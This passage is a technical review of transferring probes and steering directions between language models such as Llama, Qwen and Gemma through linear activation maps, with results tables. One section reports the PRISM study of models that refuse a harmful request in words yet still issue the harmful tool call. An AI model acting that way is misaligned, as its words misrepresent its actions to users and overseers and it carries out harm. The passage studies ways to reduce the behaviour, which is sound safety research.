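where $\lVert M\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The penalty $\gamma$ discourages large entries that merely fit noise. It is useful because each row of $M$ can have 4,096 numbers, and Sadeghi and Becker fitted them from 12,800 texts.

A low-rank map is more restricted because it keeps only the $k$ main directions of each model's hidden states and fits a small $k\times k$ matrix between them. Fitting this matrix takes fewer texts, but the map discards any part of the steering direction outside those $k$ directions. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't stretch one axis more than another.

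The offset $b$ matters for predicting hidden states but drops out when one maps a direction. If the source state moves from $h$ to $h+v$, the predicted target state moves by

$$\big[M(h+v)+b\big]-\big[Mh+b\big] = Mv .$$

The length of $Mv$ is a poor guide to steering strength, because the penalty shrinks it and the map loses whatever it can't predict. The length of hidden states also varies widely between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, it was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

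Fitting a map requires access to the target's activations, and someone with that access can usually compute a mean difference directly in the target from far fewer texts than the map needs. A map is more useful when the target rarely shows the behavior, when labels are expensive, or when only the source has a fine-tuned version to compare with. Once fitted, it can also transfer other directions from the same source layer.

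### Why a probe needs the reverse map

A steering direction is a shift in the hidden state, but a probe is a set of weights for scoring one. To score the target's hidden states with the source's probe $w_A$, one has to translate them back into the source's coordinates. With a reverse map $h_A \approx M_{B\to A}h_B + b'$, the score becomes

$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\big)\cdot h_B + w_A\cdot b' .$$

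The target's probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, the old probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change which text scores higher.

The two-axis example used earlier to compare probes and mean differences shows both rules at work. There the mean difference was $(2,1)$ and the best probe was $(0.5,4)$. Suppose the target has three entries and the maps, with no offsets, are

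$$M_{A\to B}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{B\to A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The forward map sends the steering direction $(2,1)$ to $(2,2,3)$. The transpose of the reverse map sends the probe $(0.5,4)$ to $(0.5,2,0)$. A source state of $(3,1)$ corresponds to $(3,2,4)$ in the target, and both score 5.5. Adding the steering direction raises the score by 5 in either model.

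Sending the probe through the forward map instead would give $(0.5,8,4.5)$, which computes $5h_1+20.5h_2$ in terms of the source's two entries. This probe weights the second entry about four times as heavily as the first, compared with eight times for the original probe, so it can rank texts differently. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation's reverse is the rotation itself.

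Sadeghi and Becker take both rules from work on model stitching, which trains the forward and reverse maps together so that each undoes the other. That work moved sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. But it tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so the results don't show which of the two transfers better.

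### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker ran that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They moved truthfulness and sentiment directions from each model into the other two, using the appropriate rule for each role, and compared them with the target model's own directions. The table gives the moved directions' performance as a share of that of the target's own directions. This is the share of the AUROC above 0.5 for probes, and the share of the mean difference's effect at the same side effect for steering.

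| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

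Mapped probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance detection, and mapped mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. Steering kept a smaller share than detection in 11 of the 12 cases. Results were similar for the trivia concept from the earlier tests, where probes kept 89–96% and mean differences kept 30–79%.

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 0.8 for strong sharing and 0.5 for weak sharing. In nine of the twelve cases, the steering share fell between these thresholds, which makes the result inconclusive by their rule. Steering still kept 53–72% of its effect in those cases, so the data don't neatly separate the pairs whose steering directions transfer from those whose directions don't.

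The advantage of probes is also smaller than the table suggests, because AUROC changes slowly near its maximum. If two bell-shaped classes lie 2.8 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.976. Losing a third of that gap lowers the AUROC only to 0.907, so the probe keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap itself, mapped probes kept 65–79% of it. By that measure, probes beat steering in nine of twelve cases, including all six for truthfulness. Because every case shares models with others, the count is better read as a pattern in three models than as twelve separate tests.

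Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's hidden states on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Fitting the map on text closer to the intended use might recover some of the effect, but would make the map less general.

Gemma's mean differences kept 62–81% of the steering effect under the steering rule but only −13% to 7% under the probe rule. The near-zero results serve as a control, because those pushes had the same side effect but pointed in the wrong direction.

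Directions other than the mean difference may also be worth moving. For sentiment, directions a little closer to the probe ($\lambda=10\tau$ in the earlier notation) steered better than the mean difference after mapping in all six cases, and in Qwen they beat the target's own mean difference by 10–20%. For truthfulness, they helped only when the target was Llama.

### From a small model to a larger one

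Models of different sizes from one family should be easier to connect, because they usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposing that if two models share a tokenizer and learn from the same data, some layer of one should be approximately a linear function, plus an offset, of some layer of the other.

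Their argument starts from a universal set of features that both models learn. Let $f$ be a long vector that combines all the features active in a text, and suppose that each model stores a compressed version of it:

$$h_A = P_A f + b_A, \qquad h_B = P_B f + b_B .$$

The map from model A to model B inverts A's compression $P_A$ as well as possible and then applies B's compression $P_B$, so $M = P_B P_A^{+}$, where $P_A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P_A$. This relies on both models activating the same features with the same strengths, which is a problem because a larger model presumably represents features that a smaller one does not. No map can recover information missing from the source model's activations. A linear map from a narrower model also reaches only part of the wider model's space. Activation vectors have 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model, so every direction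 mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model lies in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions.

Bello and colleagues found that steering vectors from the 2B model could steer the 9B model after passing through a fixed map. In one example, a vector for talking about dogs turned a continuation about religious change into one about a dog-catcher and fleas. They also found that the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders trained on the two models were roughly linear functions of each other, more so than random matrices of the same size. Random matrices are a weak baseline, though, and the result doesn't show that a particular behavior will transfer.

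The hypothesis may also be stronger than transfer requires. Sadeghi and Becker's directions kept roughly half or more of their effect when mapped between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, even though these models have different tokenizers and training mixtures.

### A math direction from Qwen3-4B

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to move an ability, rather than something a model can express in a single answer, such as truthfulness or sentiment. Their method, UNLOCK, needs no labeled answers or gradients. They ran Qwen3-4B and its base version on the same math prompts and averaged the differences between their hidden states, or took the first principal component of those differences. They then fitted a low-rank map from the 4B base model to the 14B base model and added the mapped direction at every layer, keeping each hidden state's original length.

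The table shows accuracy in percent on four math tests. The second and third rows differ in the texts used to compute the direction, fit the map and choose the settings.

| Model | AGIEval Math | DeepMind Math | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base | 61.1 | 78.8 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| 14B base, steered with a few examples from the same test | 64.1 | 79.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| 14B base, steered with other math data | 71.3 | 82.4 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
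| 14B post-trained | 67.8 | 80.1 | 27.9 | 37.8 |
| 4B post-trained | 75.6 | 88.4 | 31.5 | 39.8 |

On AGIEval Math, steering raised the 14B base model's score from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. That is a large gain for a method without training, but the post-trained 14B model was a weak baseline in these tests. It did worse than the post-trained 4B model on all four benchmarks, and worse than its own base version on Minerva Math. Balasubramanian and colleagues used no chat templates and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models trained for chat and long reasoning.

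The post-trained 4B model also beat the steered 14B model on three of the four tests. The direction comes from the 4B model, so anyone who uses this method already has that model and could run it instead.

Qwen3-14B was also the best case on AGIEval Math. With directions from smaller models in the same families and other math data, Qwen3-8B rose from 53.6% to 57.6%, Qwen2.5-14B from 52.2% to 55.5%, and Ministral 3 8B from 50.7% to 54.0%. All three still scored below their post-trained versions, Ministral 3 8B by more than 16 points.

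The method is sensitive to its settings. With 512 texts, the map's error rose once its rank went much beyond 128. At a rank of 512, the map has as many components as there are texts, so it can fit every text exactly, including the noise. In one example at that rank, the steered model reasoned in Chinese about an English question. At very low ranks, its reasoning shrank to fragments. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used examples from the same test, they chose the settings on 32 questions. Accuracy measured on so few questions has a standard error of about 9 points, so this search can easily pick a setting that scored well by chance. That may partly explain why the larger set of other math data worked better for Qwen3-14B.

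### Does the direction bring out an ability the target already has?

Balasubramanian and colleagues think their directions amplify abilities the target acquired in pretraining and can't add new ones. The best evidence comes from a simpler experiment on step-by-step reasoning. They computed the direction in one model from prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step, then moved it to another model in the same family that didn't receive the instruction. The last column shows how the target performed when it was asked to reason step by step.

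| Target | Source | GSM8K, no steering | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, asked to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | 7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1B | 10.0% | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13B | 10.0% | 36.1% | 53.8% |

An instruction can't give a model new skills, so the last column independently measures the skills each model already had. Steering helped a lot in the models that the instruction helped a lot, and it did little for Gemma 2 2B, which barely benefited from the instruction either. This supports the claim for step-by-step reasoning.

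Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that directions transfer better from small models to large ones, and suggest that large models have most of the abilities of small ones. In the Gemma rows, the difference could come from the source or the target, because the 9B model also gained far more from the instruction. OLMo 2 7B allows a cleaner comparison because it received directions from both a smaller and a larger model. It scored 27 points higher on GSM8K with the direction from the 1B model than with the one from the 13B model, but the two scores were within a point of each other on two other math tests. Each direction had its own settings, so the size of the source may not explain even the GSM8K gap.

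The claim is harder to test for the math directions because every model in that experiment had already received the instruction to reason. Gemma 3 12B's score on AGIEval Math rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, while its post-trained version scored 76.7%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the base model lacks the ability, but the map or the source direction could also have failed. The claim also becomes circular if the only evidence of a hidden ability is that steering reveals it.

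If a transfer fails, sampling many answers per problem from the unsteered base model can help find the cause, since occasional correct solutions would show that the model has the ability. A second check is to compute the direction from the target model's own base and post-trained versions. If that direction worked, the map between the models would have caused the failure. Balasubramanian and colleagues concede that their definitions are incomplete, because step-by-step reasoning was hard to move into Gemma 2 2B even though it should be the simpler ability.

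Part of the gain may come from how answers begin. Steered models started far more often with phrases such as "To solve the", and they repeated themselves less. Giving the unsteered model the opening phrase, as Sinii and colleagues did with the word "To", would be an easy control.

### Fewer unsafe tool calls

Some behaviors are too rare in a well-behaved model to provide many examples. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studies one in which a language model refuses a harmful request in words but still issues the tool call that carries it out, such as a call to edit records. The paper counts an answer as unsafe if it proposes a valid call that would advance the harmful request, whatever the surrounding text says.

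Each model answered every prompt four times, which gave each prompt a share of unsafe answers. The direction is the average of the prompts' hidden states, each weighted by how far that prompt's share lies above or below the average share, so it points towards unsafe calls. Subtracting it during generation should make such calls less common.

When a model gives few unsafe answers, a quantized copy can supply the labels. The 4-bit copy answers the same prompts, while the hidden states still come from the original. On the prompts used to compute the direction, the copy of Ministral 3 8B gave unsafe answers 27% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. The copy of Llama 3.1 8B, however, gave fewer unsafe answers than its original.

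The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe call. The last column gives the change in accuracy that the intervention caused on 914 legitimate tool-use tasks. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Direction from | Before | After | Change (95% interval) | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own labels | 69.5% | 42.8% | −26.5 (−31.6 to −20.4) | −2.5 |
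| Llama 3.1 8B | Quantized copy's labels | 69.5% | 44.3% | −25.1 (−30.8 to −18.2) | −2.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Its own labels | 20.6% | 14.6% | −6.0 (−10.8 to −1.0) | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Quantized copy's labels | 20.6% | 15.0% | −5.6 (−10.1 to −0.8) | −0.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Ministral 3 8B, mapped | 18.6% | 10.9% | −7.7 (−12.6 to −1.9) | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, mapped | 48.4% | 13.0% | −35.2 (−46.5 to −23.2) | 0.0 |

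The quantized copy's labels worked about as well as the original's, as expected, since the two sets of labels gave directions with a cosine of about 0.98 in each model. Bonás and colleagues did not test for a reduction in unsafe calls in the two Qwen models, because those models made too few such calls for them to choose a strength.

The directions came from prompts in five languages other than Arabic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with quantized labels still reduced unsafe calls in Arabic by 21.95 points. The interval is wide, from 2.63 to 44.12 points, because the test had only 44 answers from 11 scenarios. With the model's own labels the reduction was 26.19 points, but that interval included zero, and Ministral 3 8B showed no clear change. This result concerns transfer between languages within one model. Bonás and colleagues tested legitimate tool use only in English, so the effect on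 it in Arabic is unknown.

A low-rank map fitted on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts transferred the direction computed from the smaller model's own labels to the larger models. Choosing the steering strength still required each larger model's answers.

In Llama 3.1 70B, a direction computed in the larger model itself did no better than the mapped one, reducing unsafe calls by 29.9 points at the same nominal strength. In Ministral 3 14B, the native direction reduced unsafe calls by 10.5 points at matched strength, compared with 7.7 for the mapped one, but it also lowered the score on legitimate tasks by 3.4 points. At the weaker strength that the selection procedure chose for it, the native direction reduced unsafe calls by only 2.8 points.

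Random directions changed the larger models' unsafe calls by at most 1.6 points. In Llama 3.1 70B, stricter controls came closer to matching the mapped direction's effect. A direction computed after shuffling the labels between groups of scenarios reduced unsafe calls by 17.6 points, half as much as the mapped direction did. This result comes from only one shuffle, and the same control raised unsafe calls in Ministral 3 14B, so its effect is very uncertain.

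A direction computed from whether the model made any tool call reduced unsafe calls by 28.4 points. In the smaller models, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the direction for unsafe calls. On these harmful requests, calling a tool and doing harm nearly always occur together, so the labels can hardly distinguish them. The steering may therefore make the model less likely to call tools in general. Accuracy on legitimate tasks hardly fell, perhaps because the models were so likely to make those calls that steering didn't prevent them.

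The estimated reduction also depends on which model judges whether a call is unsafe. Three language models judged the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, and no human checked their labels. Two of the judges, Claude and Grok, disagreed on 59% of the 952 answers that contained a candidate call. The estimated reduction was 38.6 points with Claude as judge and 12.4 points with Grok. The estimates of the proportion of unsafe calls removed were much closer, at 72% with Claude and 68% with Grok.

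An instruction to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests reduced unsafe calls more than steering did in both larger models. The system prompt in the table's tests only described the tools. Adding the instruction, without steering, lowered the rate of unsafe calls to 4.4% in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.8% in Ministral 3 14B. Llama 3.1 8B largely failed to follow the instruction and still made unsafe calls 53.9% of the time. Steering it with its own direction as well lowered the rate to 16.9%, so combining the two can help in a model that follows instructions poorly.

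Most of these tests only recorded proposed calls. In a separate benchmark that executed the model's calls in simulated environments, the direction with quantized labels reduced Llama 3.1 8B's share of unsafe runs from 59.5% to 41.5%.

### A better fit need not mean better steering

The error of an activation map can be measured without steering, but the results don't support using it to predict how well directions transfer. Sadeghi and Becker's maps into Gemma fitted neutral text best, explaining about 70% of the variance, but truthfulness directions lost the most when moved into Gemma. Maps into Qwen explained only 53–56%, yet directions moved into Qwen kept the most. In Bonás and colleagues' experiments, the normalized prediction error was 0.25 for Ministral and 0.60 for Llama, but the mapped direction removed about 41% of unsafe calls in the larger Ministral model and 73% in the larger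 Llama model.

A map between two models' hidden states can explain most of the variance in the target's states and still lose the steering direction. For example, suppose the target's hidden states have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another. A map that predicts the first axis perfectly and ignores the second explains 90% of the variance, but it sends a direction along the second axis to zero. Perfectly predicting only the second axis would preserve that direction, even though it explains just 10% of the variance.

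Similarity to the target model's own direction also doesn't reliably predict how well a moved direction will steer. Sentiment directions moved into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they kept 72% and 70% of that direction's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along axes that have little to do with sentiment, so a mapped direction can point away from those axes and still push along the ones that affect sentiment.

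The choice of layers adds another uncertainty. Balasubramanian and colleagues match layers by relative depth, but Bonás and colleagues choose the layer in each model where a probe works best. Their method paired a layer 84% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B with one 99% of the way through the 70B model. Only one layer comes after the chosen layer in the 70B model, so steering there probably works mostly by directly changing the scores of vocabulary tokens, for instance by making the tokens that begin a tool call less likely.

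A many-to-many layer map avoids choosing a single partner by predicting each target layer from several source layers:

$$h_B^{(\ell)} \approx \sum_k M_{\ell k}\,h_A^{(k)} + b_\ell .$$

The extra flexibility makes overfitting easier. With all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B as inputs, each row of the map has 131,072 numbers to fit, compared with 4,096 for a single layer. The map also needs a shift for every source layer in the sum. Above the steered layer, these shifts vary with the text, so one has to run the steered source model on many texts and average the changes.
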